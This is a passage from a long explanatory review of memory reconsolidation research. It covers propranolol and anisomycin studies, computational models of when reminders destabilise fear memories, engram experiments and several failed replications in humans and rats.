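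Too much surprise also seems to keep a memory from becoming changeable, which leaves a narrow window. In 2014 Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt taught volunteers that a shock followed every second appearance of a picture. The next day, the volunteers would expect no shock the first time they saw the picture, but would expect one the second time. Those who saw it once, without a shock, before taking propranolol kept their fear. Those who saw it twice without a shock lost much of their fear, and those who saw it four times kept theirs. Seeing it four times did not produce extinction either, which matches the gap in the rat experiments.

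### The Amsterdam replication

Kindt's laboratory tried to repeat the 2014 experiment in a preregistered study of 91 students in three groups, a larger sample than the original (Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues, 2022, *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*).

| Group | Unshocked pictures on day 2 | Surprises intended | Fear on day 3 in 2014 | Students in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
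| No prediction error | 1 | None | Intact | 30 |
| Single prediction error | 2 | One | Much reduced | 31 |
| Multiple prediction errors | 4 | Several | Intact | 30 |

On the first day, each student saw one coloured pattern six times, with a mild shock to the wrist on every second showing, and another pattern six times with no shock. The experimenters measured fear by how hard students blinked at a loud noise while a pattern was on the screen. On the second day, everyone took 40 mg of propranolol after the reminder. On the third day, the experimenters showed both patterns repeatedly without shocks, then gave three shocks without warning and tested whether the fear returned (reinstatement).

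The experimenters had made two changes. They replaced the original pictures, a spider and a gun, with neutral patterns because students in a pilot did not learn to fear one picture more than the other. The pilot students had also struggled to learn the shock rule, so the new instructions said that a shock would follow every other showing instead of half the showings.

Propranolol was expected to remove the difference between responses to the shocked and safe patterns in the single-error group but not in the other two. On the first trial of the third day, none of the three groups showed this difference, mainly because the students now blinked hard at the safe pattern as well. Stemerding and colleagues find the result hard to interpret because the two control groups showed no specific fear against which to judge the drug's effect. They don't think propranolol worked in every group, because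 responses to the shocked pattern had not fallen.

The reinstatement test is more informative. After the three shocks, students in all groups again responded more to the shocked pattern than to the safe one. The Bayes factor for a difference between the groups was 0.09, so the data were about eleven times more likely if the groups did not differ than if they did. This is fairly good evidence against an effect of propranolol in the single-error group, although the test followed a long extinction session that had worked poorly in every group.

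It is less clear why the drug failed. The students rated how strongly they expected a shock at each showing. In 2014 these ratings dropped after the reminder in the groups that were meant to be surprised, but in 2022 they did not drop in any group, so perhaps the second picture surprised nobody. Stemerding and colleagues then compared the 13 students in the single-error group whose expectations did fall with the 18 whose did not. The two subgroups responded alike, so a lack of surprise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Blood pressure and heart rate fell after the pill, as expected with propranolol, but there was no placebo group, so some of that fall could be due to 90 minutes of rest.

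Stemerding and colleagues suggest that the fear memory may have been too strong to destabilise, since strong fear memories often extinguish poorly. They also suggest that the clearer instructions backfired. A student who is certain that every second picture brings a shock, and then receives none, may conclude that the experiment has entered a new phase with its own rules, which would leave the old memory unchanged. This idea comes from the model that Gershman and colleagues published in 2017.

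### The latent-cause model: old cause or new?

This model builds on Gershman and Niv's theory that animals infer which hidden, or latent, cause is behind each trial. One cause might correspond to a period when tones are followed by shocks, and another to a period when they aren't. The animal stores a separate cue-to-outcome weight for each cause, like the tone's acquisition and extinction weights in the earlier example. The model adds a rule for how much each weight changes on each trial.

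The animal first gives each cause a score. For an old cause, it computes 1 divided by the time since each past trial it has attributed to that cause, and adds these up. A new cause always scores a small constant, α. Causes that have been active often and recently therefore score higher, but a new cause is always possible.

When the outcome arrives, the animal compares it with what each cause predicted:

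probability of cause k ∝ score of k × exp(−(outcome − *w*ₖ)² / 2σ²)

The weight *w*ₖ is the outcome that cause k predicts when the cue is present, and σ² is how much the animal expects outcomes to vary by chance. The symbol ∝ means the animal divides each product by the total over all causes, so the probabilities add up to 1. The full model includes a similar term for how well each cause predicts the cue, which matters little here because the cue is the same throughout.

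The animal then updates each weight:

change in *w*ₖ = learning rate × probability of k × (outcome − *w*ₖ)

This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with one extra factor, the probability that the cause was active. A larger prediction error directly increases the correction to the old weight, but it also reduces the correction by making the old cause a less likely explanation. The old weight therefore changes most when the error is moderate.

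Gershman and colleagues model a drug such as anisomycin as a further reduction in the weights. The drug multiplies each weight by 1 minus the probability of its cause, which expresses the trace dominance rule numerically, since the weights of the most probable cause lose the largest fraction of their value.

Suppose the tone has reached a weight of 0.89 after ten pairings with a shock of size 1. In the published simulations, α is 0.1 and a day lasts 20 time units. If the pairings came one time unit apart, the old cause's score a day later is 1/20 + 1/21 + … + 1/29, or about 0.41. A new cause's score is α, or 0.1, so the old cause has a starting probability of about 0.8. Suppose also that σ² is 0.1 and that the learning rate is still 0.2.

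Suppose the reminder is the tone with a half-strength shock, an outcome of 0.5. The old cause predicted 0.89, so its error is 0.39 and its product is 0.8 × exp(−0.39²/0.2), or 0.374. A new cause starts with a weight of 0, so its error is 0.5 and its product is 0.2 × exp(−0.5²/0.2), or 0.057. The probability of the old cause is then 0.374/(0.374 + 0.057), or 0.87. If no shock comes, the old cause has an error of 0.89 and the new cause has an error of 0, so the probability of the old cause drops to 0.07.

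| Reminder | Error under the old cause | Probability of the old cause | Old weight after the reminder | Old weight after reminder and drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone with full shock | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Tone with half-strength shock | −0.39 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Tone with no shock | −0.89 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

The mild surprise lowers the old weight by 0.07. The large surprise lowers it by only 0.01, although its error is more than twice as big, because the animal attributes the trial almost entirely to a new cause, under which the tone predicts nothing. The animal therefore forms a new memory and keeps the old one. The drug nearly wipes out the old weight after the mild surprise and hardly changes it after the large one.

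σ² determines how big a surprise must be to count as large. Gershman and colleagues set it to 0.4, and at that value the old cause still has a probability of about 0.6 after a shock is omitted. That is why, in their simulations, anisomycin causes amnesia after a single tone without a shock, as it did in Nader's rats. More tones without shocks build up evidence for a new cause, so the drug then affects the extinction memory and leaves the fear memory intact.

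The effect of age follows from the scores. After a month, which the published simulations count as 200 time units, the old cause scores only 0.05, and its probability when the tone comes without a shock falls from 0.6 to about 0.15. The effect of strength follows from the errors, because a missing shock is more surprising when the tone has been learned better.

The time between reminders matters too. Gershman and colleagues simulate an experiment in which animals heard two unshocked tones and then received a drug that blocks protein synthesis. With an hour between the tones, the fear survived. With gaps of six hours, a day and a week, the later fear was progressively weaker. In the model, the animal attributes two unshocked tones close together to one new cause, but if they are a week apart, it is more likely to attribute the second to the old cause. The result holds only if α is not too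 large, because otherwise the animal attributes the second tone to yet another new cause.

### The attractor network: two patterns in competition

Osan, Tort and Amaral (2011) had earlier reached similar conclusions in *A Mismatch-Based Model for Memory Reconsolidation and Extinction in Attractor Networks* by simulating 100 interconnected neurons. In such a network, learning strengthens the connections among neurons that are active together. If some of them later become active, they tend to activate the rest, and the network settles into the stored pattern, which is called an attractor.

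One set of neurons in the simulation represents the training box, a second represents shock and a third represents safety. The fear memory is a pattern of box and shock neurons, and the extinction memory is a pattern of box and safety neurons. During a reminder, the network receives an input that combines the two. Osan and colleagues assume that the animal at first sees the box as dangerous and gradually comes to see it as safe, so a short reminder gives an input close to the fear pattern and a long one gives an input close to the safety pattern. The connections change only after the activity has settled:

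change in connections = −decay + Hebbian learning + mismatch-induced degradation

Hebbian learning strengthens whichever pattern the network settled into, and the simulated anisomycin blocks it. Mismatch-induced degradation weakens the connections responsible for any difference between the input and the settled pattern, and the drug does not block it. Together, these two processes produce the three results as reminder length varies on a scale from 0 to 10.

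At length 1, the input matches the fear pattern and the network settles into it. There is almost no mismatch, so little degradation occurs and the drug makes no difference.

At length 6, the input is mixed but the network still settles into the fear pattern. The mismatch weakens the fear connections. Without the drug, Hebbian learning repairs them at the same time and the fear stays high. The drug blocks this repair, so the fear drops.

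At length 10, the input is so close to the safety pattern that the network settles there instead. The input now matches that pattern, so nothing degrades the fear connections. Without the drug, the network stores the safety pattern and the fear declines. The drug prevents this storage, so the fear remains.

The switch comes at about length 8. Stronger initial training moves it, as in the animal experiments. Anisomycin then does much less harm to the fear memory at length 4, and it causes amnesia at length 10 because the network is still settling into the fear pattern. Osan and colleagues also simulated a drug that blocks degradation. By itself it had no effect on the fear after one reminder, but it protected the memory from anisomycin, as proteasome inhibitors had done in animals in 2008.

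The explanation is simple, since two rules together produce all three results. But the results depend on the assumption that the input drifts steadily from danger to safety. The network also doesn't represent the time between sessions. Osan and colleagues have to assume that memories grow stronger with age to explain why old memories resist change, whereas in the latent-cause model this resistance follows from the scores. The latent-cause model works trial by trial, so it has to represent a longer reminder as a greater number of reminders.

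### Can a boundary condition be wrong?

Critics can reasonably object that boundary conditions protect the reconsolidation hypothesis from refutation. According to a glossary in *Fear not*, researchers usually infer these conditions from a lack of amnesia. If an animal keeps its memory after a reminder and a drug, they conclude that the memory was too old or too strong. Without a direct marker of destabilisation, nobody can tell whether the reminder in a failed experiment was too short, too long or in between, or whether it carried too little surprise or too much.

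*Perioperative Propranolol Against Dental Anxiety* reports a trial in which propranolol did no better than placebo in people afraid of dental surgery. The researchers suggest "in hindsight" that the patients had no prediction error, because they expected an unpleasant operation and had one. That may be true, but the researchers probably would not have suggested it if the drug had worked.

*The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory* notes that evidence for boundary conditions usually comes from a single reminder procedure, and that longer or more novel reminders have destabilised old and strong memories. Some researchers conclude that no true boundary conditions exist. This makes the objection worse, because for every failure there may then be some untried reminder that would have worked. Stemerding and colleagues conclude that the conditions may be more complicated than anyone had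 thought, or that something other than disrupted reconsolidation may have reduced fear in the earlier studies. *How Fear Memory is Updated* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) still describes the balance between reconsolidation and extinction at retrieval as unpredictable.

The best reply is that a model with explicit rules fixes its predictions before the experiment. Osan and colleagues predicted that once the extinction memory dominates, a reminder containing a hint of shock should make that memory vulnerable too, and they cite a first experiment that found this. A later network with the same degradation term, in *Shifting from fear to safety through deconditioning-update*, implies that a weak shock during each reminder should reduce fear faster than no shock and leave less renewal. The latent-cause example gives the same ordering for a single reminder. This prediction is useful to test because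 common sense would not suggest shocking a frightened animal again to calm it.

The two models also disagree about what the drug does after a fully expected reminder. In the first row of the latent-cause table, the tone comes with exactly the shock that the animal expects, so the old cause is almost certain and the drug destroys its weight. In the attractor network, a fully expected reminder produces no mismatch, and the drug does nothing. The 2013 Amsterdam result supports the network. The amnesia that Duvarci and Nader found after a reminder that included a shock seems to support the latent-cause model, unless their rats were still learning. An experimenter could settle this by training animals until their fear stops rising, then giving one more pairing followed by anisomycin. If the memory survived, the latent-cause model would need a different rule for the drug.

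*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* describes an extinction procedure that erases a memory, and reports that several latent-cause models cannot explain the erasure while a rival model of learning can.

The reply is weaker when modellers are free to choose the settings afterwards. Gershman and colleagues used almost the same settings throughout, but they picked them by judgement, and raising α first weakens and then restores the simulated effect of the drug. A modeller could therefore explain away a null result by adjusting α as easily as by invoking an old memory. This would be harder if the experimenter measured α first. Gershman and colleagues cite earlier work in which estimates of α, fitted to each person's behaviour, predicted how much of their fear recovered spontaneously. An experimenter could estimate each volunteer's α the same way during training, and state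 before giving any drug whose memories the reminder should destabilise.

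## Is the memory removed, or only harder to express?

A model could correctly predict when a reminder destabilises a memory without explaining what the drug then does to it. When Nader's rats stopped freezing at the tone, the tone's acquisition weight might have fallen from 0.89 to 0.09. Or the weight might have stayed at 0.89 while the tone became only a tenth as effective at retrieving the memory, since 0.1 × 0.89 is also about 0.09. The rats would freeze equally little in both cases. The difference matters to patients because a fear that is still stored but hard to retrieve might come back.

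### Four explanations of the same forgetting

Schroyens, Beckers and Luyten think much of the argument over what causes reminder-dependent amnesia is about whether the animal has lost the memory or cannot retrieve it (*Appraising reconsolidation theory and its empirical validation*, 2022).

Reconsolidation theory takes the storage view, in which the original trace is altered or gone. The simplest alternative is failed access, in which the trace is intact but the cue no longer retrieves it.

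Pascale Gisquet-Verrier and colleagues proposed a more specific kind of retrieval failure. In their account, a reminder lets the animal add whatever is salient at the time to the memory, including how it feels under the drug, but does not destabilise the memory. A day later the drug has worn off, so the animal lacks one of the features that would help it retrieve the memory.

The controls in the 2000 experiment do not exclude this drug-state explanation. Rats that received anisomycin without hearing the tone were not using the memory, so it could not become attached to the drug state. Rats infused six hours after the tone had presumably stopped using the memory by then. Rats tested four hours after infusion may still have been partly drugged, and so in a state similar to the one that followed the reminder. That would explain why they froze normally, though it depends on how long the drug's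 effects last.

The remaining explanation is that the drug somehow strengthens the slight extinction that most reminders cause, creating a competing memory while the old fear memory survives. But Duvarci and Nader also found amnesia when the reminder was a tone paired with its shock, which is hard to explain this way because such a reminder should not cause extinction.

| Explanation | Original acquisition weight | What should bring the fear back |
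|---|---|---|
| Altered trace | Lowered | Only new learning |
| Failed access | Unchanged | Anything that reaches the memory by another route |
| Drug state | Unchanged | The same drug again before the test, or a test that closely resembles the reminder |
| Competing memory | Unchanged | Time, a new place or an unsignalled outcome, as after extinction |

If the fear returns in a recovery test without new training, at least part of the old memory must have survived, but if it doesn't return, the experimenter may just not have found the right prompt. Some supporters of reconsolidation also accept that a drug may alter only part of a destabilised trace, in which case a partial return of the fear would not count against their view.

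### Recovering a lost memory with light

In 2015 Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues found a way to bypass the cue. They used mice whose neurons would make a light-sensitive channel if active during a chosen period, so that blue light could later make the same neurons fire. They labelled cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, while the mice learned to fear a box. Neuroscientists use the term engram cells for cells that help store a memory and whose activity can bring it back.

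Immediately after the shocks, the mice received an injection of anisomycin or a drug-free solution. The next day the anisomycin mice froze much less in the box. A day later the experimenters put all the mice in a different box and switched the light on and off every three minutes. Both groups froze only while the light was on, and by about the same amount. The next day, in the training box with no light, the anisomycin mice were amnesic again.

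Light did not cause freezing in mice that had never received a shock, so it was not frightening in itself. It also did not cause freezing when the experimenters had suppressed another part of the hippocampus during training, which kept the mice from forming the memory properly. The light therefore seems to have revived something that training had left behind.

That experiment tested the original consolidation of a memory, but Ryan and colleagues also ran one with a reminder. They trained and labelled 22 mice, confirmed that light made them freeze, and returned them to the training box the next day. Half then received anisomycin. These mice froze less in the box a day later, but they still froze in response to the light the day after that. This is direct evidence that anisomycin after a reminder impairs access to the memory, at least for fear of a place.

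The recordings suggest how this could happen. In untreated mice, engram cells had stronger synapses and more dendritic spines than their unlabelled neighbours. Anisomycin given after training abolished both differences. But even after anisomycin, engram cells in the dentate gyrus were more likely to connect to engram cells in the next region, CA3, than to other cells there. Ryan and colleagues proposed that the pattern of connections stores the memory, and that the extra synaptic strength lets an ordinary cue activate it. In the tone example, the connections would store the 0.89 and the synaptic strength would determine how much of it the tone can retrieve.

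*Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* notes that the dose of anisomycin was moderate. A complete block of protein synthesis would have stopped the cells from making the light-sensitive channel, but a partial block may also have let them make some of the proteins that preserve memory. This objection is weaker for the reminder experiment, in which the cells already had the channel before they received the drug, but the block may have been incomplete there too.

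It is also unclear how far the result applies to Nader's rats, which feared a tone and received anisomycin directly into the amygdala. Ryan and colleagues labeled cells in the lateral amygdala while mice learned to fear a tone, then restored that fear by activating those cells with light. But those mice received the drug after training rather than after a reminder.

Light can bring back a memory that an ordinary test no longer detects. In *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus*, mice were trained so weakly that a day later they could not tell which of two objects had moved, but they explored the moved object more when the experimenters shone light on the relevant pathway. Light's success after anisomycin therefore shows that some trace remains, but it is weak evidence that any natural event could revive the memory.

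Other work makes failed access more plausible as a general cause of forgetting. Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues (2018), in *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia*, describe engram cells that survive amnesia and support full recall when light activates them. Mice, like people, forget most of what happens to them in infancy. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* reports that mice trained at 17 days old froze when light activated the labelled cells at 63 days. The review *Optogenetics* describes work on memory loss in early Alzheimer's disease in which light also retrieved a lost memory. The researchers then used light to strengthen the synapses onto the engram cells, which restored both the cells' spines and the long-term memory. This result is probably the best support for the idea that synaptic strength controls access. But none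 of these experiments involved giving a drug after a reminder, so only the 2015 experiment bears directly on reconsolidation.

### An amnesia that stays in one room

Other evidence comes from reminding animals in a different room, whereas most experiments use the same tone or box as in training. In *Generalization and Recovery of Post-Retrieval Amnesia*, Alfei, Ferrer Monti and colleagues gave rats two shocks in room A and reminded some of them in room B, which was similar enough to provoke just as much fear. After two minutes without a shock, the rats received midazolam, a sedative that strengthens inhibitory signalling in the brain and had previously caused amnesia after a reminder.

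The altered-trace explanation predicts that if room B fully retrieves the fear learned in room A, the drug will damage that fear, and the rats will be calmer in A, in B and in any similar room C. Under the drug-state explanation, the animal also adds the surroundings to the memory, so rats tested in B should remember best, because B most resembles the reminder.

Neither prediction held. Rats reminded and tested in B lost much of their fear (Cohen's d = 1.72, a very large difference from untreated rats), but rats reminded in B and tested in A lost none (d = 0.08). When the reminder took place in A, the loss carried over to B. These groups had only eight rats each, but the final experiment used 108 rats in six groups, and amnesia again appeared in B and not in A or C. The evidence for a difference between the rooms in that experiment was borderline (p = 0.05).

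Reconsolidation theory could explain why the fear of room A survived if room B reactivated only the features the two rooms shared, leaving those unique to A linked to shock. Alfei and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. They gave shocks in B at an unexpected time, reasoning that a shock should reactivate everything linked to it, but the rats still feared A. They also designed room C so that every feature it shared with A was also in B. If the drug had broken the links between the shared features and shock, the rats should not have feared C, but they did.

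Alfei and colleagues had also extinguished the fear without any drug, in similar sets of rooms, and the two sets of results are very much alike.

| Training room | Room for extinction or reminder | Test room | Fear a day after extinction | Fear a day after reminder and midazolam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | Reduced | Reduced |
| A | A | B | Reduced | Reduced |
| A | B | B | Reduced | Reduced |
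| A | B | A | Returned | Intact |
| A | B | C | Returned | Intact |

This seems to support a competing memory tied to the room, but other results don't fit that explanation. A week after extinction, the fear had come back in every group tested. By contrast, rats that were reminded in A with a mistimed shock and then received midazolam were still less afraid a week later, and rats in other groups with amnesia were still less afraid after a further mild shock. The drug therefore produced a loss that was confined to a place, like extinction, but was more durable. None of the four explanations, in its simple form, accounts for this combination.

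Alfei, De Gruy and colleagues (2021), in *Apparent reconsolidation interference without generalized amnesia*, ran the usual checks for destabilisation. The amnesia in B required a prediction error at the reminder. Midazolam had no effect when given six hours after the reminder. Rats given it immediately were still afraid 3.5 hours later and lost their fear only by the next day. Ifenprodil, which blocks one type of NMDA receptor and prevents destabilisation, protected the memory when given before the reminder. Midazolam also failed to disrupt a new fear memory when given after the original training, which counts against the possibility that the rats reminded in B had formed a separate fear memory of B and midazolam stopped it from consolidating.

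The signs that researchers usually take as evidence of an altered trace can therefore appear even when the loss disappears in another room. This evidence comes from one team and one drug, and a protein-synthesis blocker might have a different effect. The result is compatible with the garcinol experiment, in which the loss of fear carried over to new boxes, because the reminder in that experiment was the original tone.

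This asymmetry complicates therapy, because a patient bitten by a dog will not usually meet the same dog in the clinic, and treatment has to rely on a similar one. If people respond like these rats, the patient might lose the fear of the clinic's dog but still fear other dogs.

### Which part of the memory changes?

The examples so far have treated a memory as a single value, but knowing that a cue predicts something is different from being drawn to it or frightened by it. When a lever slides into a rat's cage shortly before food arrives, every rat learns that the lever predicts food. Some rats, called sign-trackers, then approach the lever itself, as if it had become attractive, while others, called goal-trackers, go to where the food will appear.

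Cogan, Shapses and colleagues (2018), in *Disrupting reconsolidation*, gave sign-tracking and goal-tracking rats propranolol after a reminder. The sign-trackers approached the lever less, and the lever produced less activity in brain circuits involved in motivation. But they still oriented towards the lever when it appeared, and the goal-trackers still went to the food site, whether the cue was a lever or a tone. The researchers concluded that the drug reduced the cue's motivational pull but left the link between cue and food intact.

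The sign-trackers provide the better evidence for this conclusion. In the same rats, after the same reminder and drug, one learned response fell while another did not. The goal-trackers' result is harder to interpret, because their memory might not have destabilised or might resist this drug. According to *Memory reconsolidation in aversive and appetitive settings*, Reichelt and Lee impaired goal-tracking by giving rats MK-801 before a reminder, though an earlier team had failed to do so with a protein-synthesis blocker. Goal-tracking memories can therefore change under some conditions, and a memory that survives propranolol might not survive another drug.

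A broad comparison in mice points in the same direction. In *Effects of Propranolol, a β-noradrenergic Antagonist, on Memory Consolidation and Reconsolidation*, Villain, Benkahoul and colleagues (2016) gave mice propranolol after reminders of several tasks. The drug impaired memory of a compartment where the mice had been shocked and of a taste followed by nausea, as well as recognition of familiar objects and their positions in a dry arena. It did not impair memory in a water maze, or in versions of the object tasks in which the mice had to swim to a hidden platform.

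Villain and colleagues reason that a mouse in a dry arena explores only if it is interested, whereas a mouse in water has to act. If the drug dulls the emotional side of a memory, the mouse will seem to have forgotten the objects in the dry arena but will still use what it knows when in the water. However, mice in the water tasks had twelve training trials, while those in the dry tasks had far fewer opportunities to learn, so stronger training alone might have protected the memory.

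People can report what they expect, so researchers can more directly separate a fear response from the conscious expectation of harm. In a 2009 experiment from Kindt's laboratory, volunteers who took propranolol around a reminder later startled less at the feared picture but still said they expected a shock. *Fear not* describes this as an effect on implicit but not explicit fear memory. Not every laboratory has found that the drop in startle lasts; one example is *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression*.

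If the split is real, the single number in the tone example is too simple. A person would need one value for how likely a shock is and another for how frightening the picture has become, and a reminder combined with a drug might lower only the second. This might be the ideal clinical result, since a patient would remember the attack but stop reliving the fear. It also complicates the question of erasure, because one part of a memory could be gone while another remained in full use. A weaker startle alone does not show whether the fear value has changed or only its route to the muscles.

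### Seven criteria and two audits

Researchers have proposed several criteria for deciding whether reconsolidation is the likely cause of an observed loss. Schroyens and colleagues collected seven of these criteria and compared them with two audits of human studies, covering various kinds of memory and intervention. Tom Hardwicke carried out one audit in 2016, and Elsey, Ast and Kindt published the other in *Human memory reconsolidation* (2018).

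| Criterion | What it helps to rule out | Used by Hardwicke | Used by Elsey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene at least a day after learning | Disruption of the original consolidation | Yes | Yes |
| Show that the loss needs both reminder and intervention | Effects of either one alone | Yes | Yes |
| Intervene after the reminder, not before | Effects on retrieval itself | Yes | No |
| Vary the delay, and find no effect once the memory has restabilised | A general effect of the intervention | Yes | Yes |
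| Test soon afterwards and again later, and find a loss only later | Immediate effects, such as sedation | Yes | Yes |
| Show that other memories are unaffected | General damage or stress | No | Yes |
| Test whether the response comes back | Temporary suppression | Yes | No |

The exact delay in the fourth criterion is uncertain because estimates of the vulnerable period range from one to six hours. Retrieval-extinction, which uses new learning instead of a drug, is an exception to the fifth criterion because fear should already be low at the early test.

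Together, the rat experiments by Nader, Doyère, Duvarci and their colleagues addressed all seven criteria. Human studies did much worse. None of the 168 studies in Hardwicke's audit met all six of its criteria, and only two of the 91 in the later audit tested all five on its list. Both audits also found studies that tested a criterion and got a result that didn't fit reconsolidation.

These counts need some care, because a study that left out a control has not failed it, and different experiments can supply different controls, as the rat work did. But experiments can fill each other's gaps only when they share a procedure, and human studies vary widely in their reminders, drugs and measures. Schroyens and colleagues describe a common shortcut. A researcher finds that a new drug lowers fear after a reminder, recalls that an older drug did the same by disrupting reconsolidation, and concludes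 that the new one works the same way. That would follow only if no other mechanism could lower fear after a reminder.

Meeting all seven criteria would still not settle whether the memory was gone. With a silent engram, fear could stay absent on every return test and still reappear when light activates the engram cells. The list also doesn't include giving the drug again before the test, which would be the most direct check of the drug-state explanation. The status of recovery tests is disputed. Elsey and colleagues left them off their list because they think that a lasting loss of fear doesn't prove reconsolidation and that its return doesn't refute it.

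Elsey, Ast and Kindt found many results consistent with reconsolidation in people, but concluded that the existing evidence could not establish the underlying brain process. Their conclusion carries some weight because Kindt's laboratory produced much of the human evidence for reconsolidation. Most of the direct evidence for the brain process comes from animal experiments, and in 2022 Schroyens and colleagues knew of no comparable systematic audit of them.

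## Can a drug given around retrieval weaken learned fear?

Researchers who wanted to test reconsolidation in people needed a safer drug than anisomycin, and most chose propranolol. Doctors have prescribed it for about fifty years, and *Paris MEM*, the protocol for a trial of trauma treatment after the 2015–16 terrorist attacks in France, describes it as having very few side effects.

Propranolol passes from the blood into the brain and blocks beta-adrenergic receptors, through which noradrenaline acts on neurons. In a symposium talk summarised in *Oral and Posters, June 8*, Kindt argued that noradrenaline is crucial for the protein synthesis that restabilises a fear memory. *From neuroscience to evidence based psychological treatments* describes an intermediate step, in which noradrenaline leads neurons to activate the gene regulator CREB, and propranolol inhibits this activation. The drug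 therefore removes one of the signals that prompt a cell to make protein, whereas anisomycin blocks protein synthesis itself. One would expect propranolol to have a weaker effect than anisomycin, and its effect may also depend on how much noradrenaline the reminder releases.

Animal experiments gave the idea some support. *Mapping memory at scale* (Sierra, Ortega-Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which rats received propranolol after a reminder, either throughout the body or directly into the amygdala. The drug disrupted their fear of a tone, although it did not disrupt the original consolidation of that fear.

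### The Amsterdam result

In 2009 Kindt, Marieke Soeter and Bram Vervliet tested propranolol in sixty healthy volunteers over three days. On the first day the volunteers saw two pictures of spiders, one of which was usually followed by a mild shock. On the second day one group took 40 mg of propranolol and, 90 minutes later, saw the feared picture once without a shock. A second group took a placebo before the same reminder, and a third took propranolol but saw no picture. On the third day the experimenters showed both pictures repeatedly without shocks, then gave three shocks without warning to see whether the fear returned.

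Their main measure of fear was the startle blink to a loud noise, and the volunteers also rated how strongly they expected a shock.

On the third day, the group that had received both propranolol and the reminder no longer startled more at the feared picture, and the three shocks did not bring the response back. The other two groups still startled more at that picture, so neither the drug nor the reminder was enough alone. All three groups knew which picture had come with shocks.

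Kindt's laboratory then repeated and extended the result several times. The loss of fear lasted a month in one study, and in others it carried over to new settings and to pictures related in meaning to the original. By 2014 the effect looked dependable enough that her group began using it to study boundary conditions.

### Two failures in people

That work began when Bos, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation*, followed nearly the same procedure as in 2009 and found no loss of fear in 24 volunteers. The experimenters then told another 20 volunteers that a shock would follow the feared picture "in most cases" instead of sometimes, so that the missing shock at the reminder would be more surprising. These volunteers showed no loss of fear either, and the experimenters pooled all 44.

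Two days after conditioning, the volunteers still startled more at the feared picture than at the safe one. The drug had apparently reached its target in the body, since systolic blood pressure fell from 120 to 107, but there was no placebo group to show how much of that fall came from sitting quietly.

The lack of a placebo group also means that propranolol might have weakened the fear a little, although it clearly did not abolish the fear, as it seemed to do in 2009. A more serious problem is that the startle response did not extinguish either. After twelve showings without a shock, volunteers who said that they expected a shock much less still blinked harder at the feared picture. Something about this sample made fear unusually persistent, so the experiment was a poor test of propranolol in particular. Bos and colleagues suggest that the volunteers did not trust what they had learned about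 the shocks. They also note that these volunteers had chosen stronger shocks than those in 2009 (17.9 mA against 13.9 mA on average). But the average in a successful study from the same laboratory was 15.5 mA, which did not differ significantly from either.

The second failure came from a different laboratory. In *Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation*, Thome, Koppe and colleagues (2016) conditioned 80 women in Mannheim to fear pictures of a spider and a snake, with a picture of a mug as the safe one. The next day each woman saw only one of the feared pictures again. Five minutes later, 20 women received propranolol and 20 received a placebo. The others listened to neutral information about the animal or watched a film trailer in a massage chair, two exercises based on existing therapies.

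On the third day, the women who had taken propranolol startled no more at the reminded picture than at the mug, but they still startled more at the feared picture they had not seen on day two. Reconsolidation predicts this selective loss, so without a placebo group the result would have looked like a success.

The women on placebo, however, responded about equally to all three pictures. The propranolol group did not fear the reminded picture significantly less than they did (p = 0.55 for the difference between groups in how that response changed relative to the mug). But it responded more strongly than the placebo group to the feared picture that nobody had reminded them of (p = 0.016). So propranolol appeared to weaken the reminded fear only because the response to the other feared picture was stronger. Thome and colleagues could not readily explain this, and with so many comparisons in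 the study it may have been chance. After three unsignalled shocks, startle rose in every group.

In the experiment by Thome and colleagues, the placebo group had no fear specific to the reminded picture on day three, so propranolol had little to remove. The later Amsterdam replication by Stemerding and colleagues had much the same problem. Blood pressure and heart rate also did not fall significantly more after propranolol than after placebo in the Thome experiment, so the drug may not have been acting strongly enough. Bos and colleagues did find a drop in blood pressure, but they had no placebo group.

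Other results are mixed. *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation*, from the same line of research as the original studies, reports that after propranolol, volunteers feared a picture they had been reminded of as much as one they had not, but their initial learning had been weak. *Propranolol-induced inhibition of unconditioned stimulus-reactivated fear memory prevents the return of fear* describes three placebo-controlled experiments with 127 volunteers. When the reminder was a picture, propranolol reduced fear of that picture only. When the reminder was the shock itself, propranolol reduced fear of every picture that had been paired with the shock, and the effect lasted at least two weeks. This result needs repeating elsewhere, but it would be very useful in therapy, since a single assault may leave a person afraid of many things.

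### What happened when Leuven repeated the rat experiments

Healthy volunteers differ in what they expect from an experiment and how closely they follow instructions. Experiments with rats avoid some of this variation, and researchers can copy a published procedure almost exactly. Beckers, who had worked with Kindt on the Amsterdam studies, set out to copy such a procedure in rats with Schroyens, Luyten and colleagues in Leuven.

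In *Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories*, Schroyens, Sigwald and colleagues (2021) concentrated on fear of a place and on midazolam, the sedative that Alfei and colleagues also used. A day after being shocked in a box, the rat returns to it for two to five minutes and then receives midazolam or saline. Its fear is tested a day later. The paper lists seven attempts to replicate published experiments as exactly as possible.

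| Experimenter | Laboratory | Rats | Amnesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the original study | Original | 20 | Yes |
| From the original study | Original | 19 | Yes |
| From the original study | Different | 12 | No |
| From the original study | Different | 15 | No |
| New | Original | 16 | No |
| New | Different | 12 | No |
| New | Different | 12 | No |

The effect appeared only when someone who had worked on the original study ran the experiment in the original laboratory, with rats from the local supplier. The same person could not produce it elsewhere, and a new experimenter could not produce it in a laboratory where others had produced it. The doses and reminder lengths were the same as in the published experiments, so the usual boundary conditions don't explain the difference.

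Bad luck is also an unlikely explanation. Schroyens and colleagues calculated each experiment's power, its chance of detecting the smallest effect that the original studies had reported. The five failed experiments had power of 87%, 93%, 87%, 68% and 99%. If effects of that size existed, the chance that all five experiments would miss them is 0.13 × 0.07 × 0.13 × 0.32 × 0.01, or about four in a million. The true effect in those settings was much more likely far smaller or absent.

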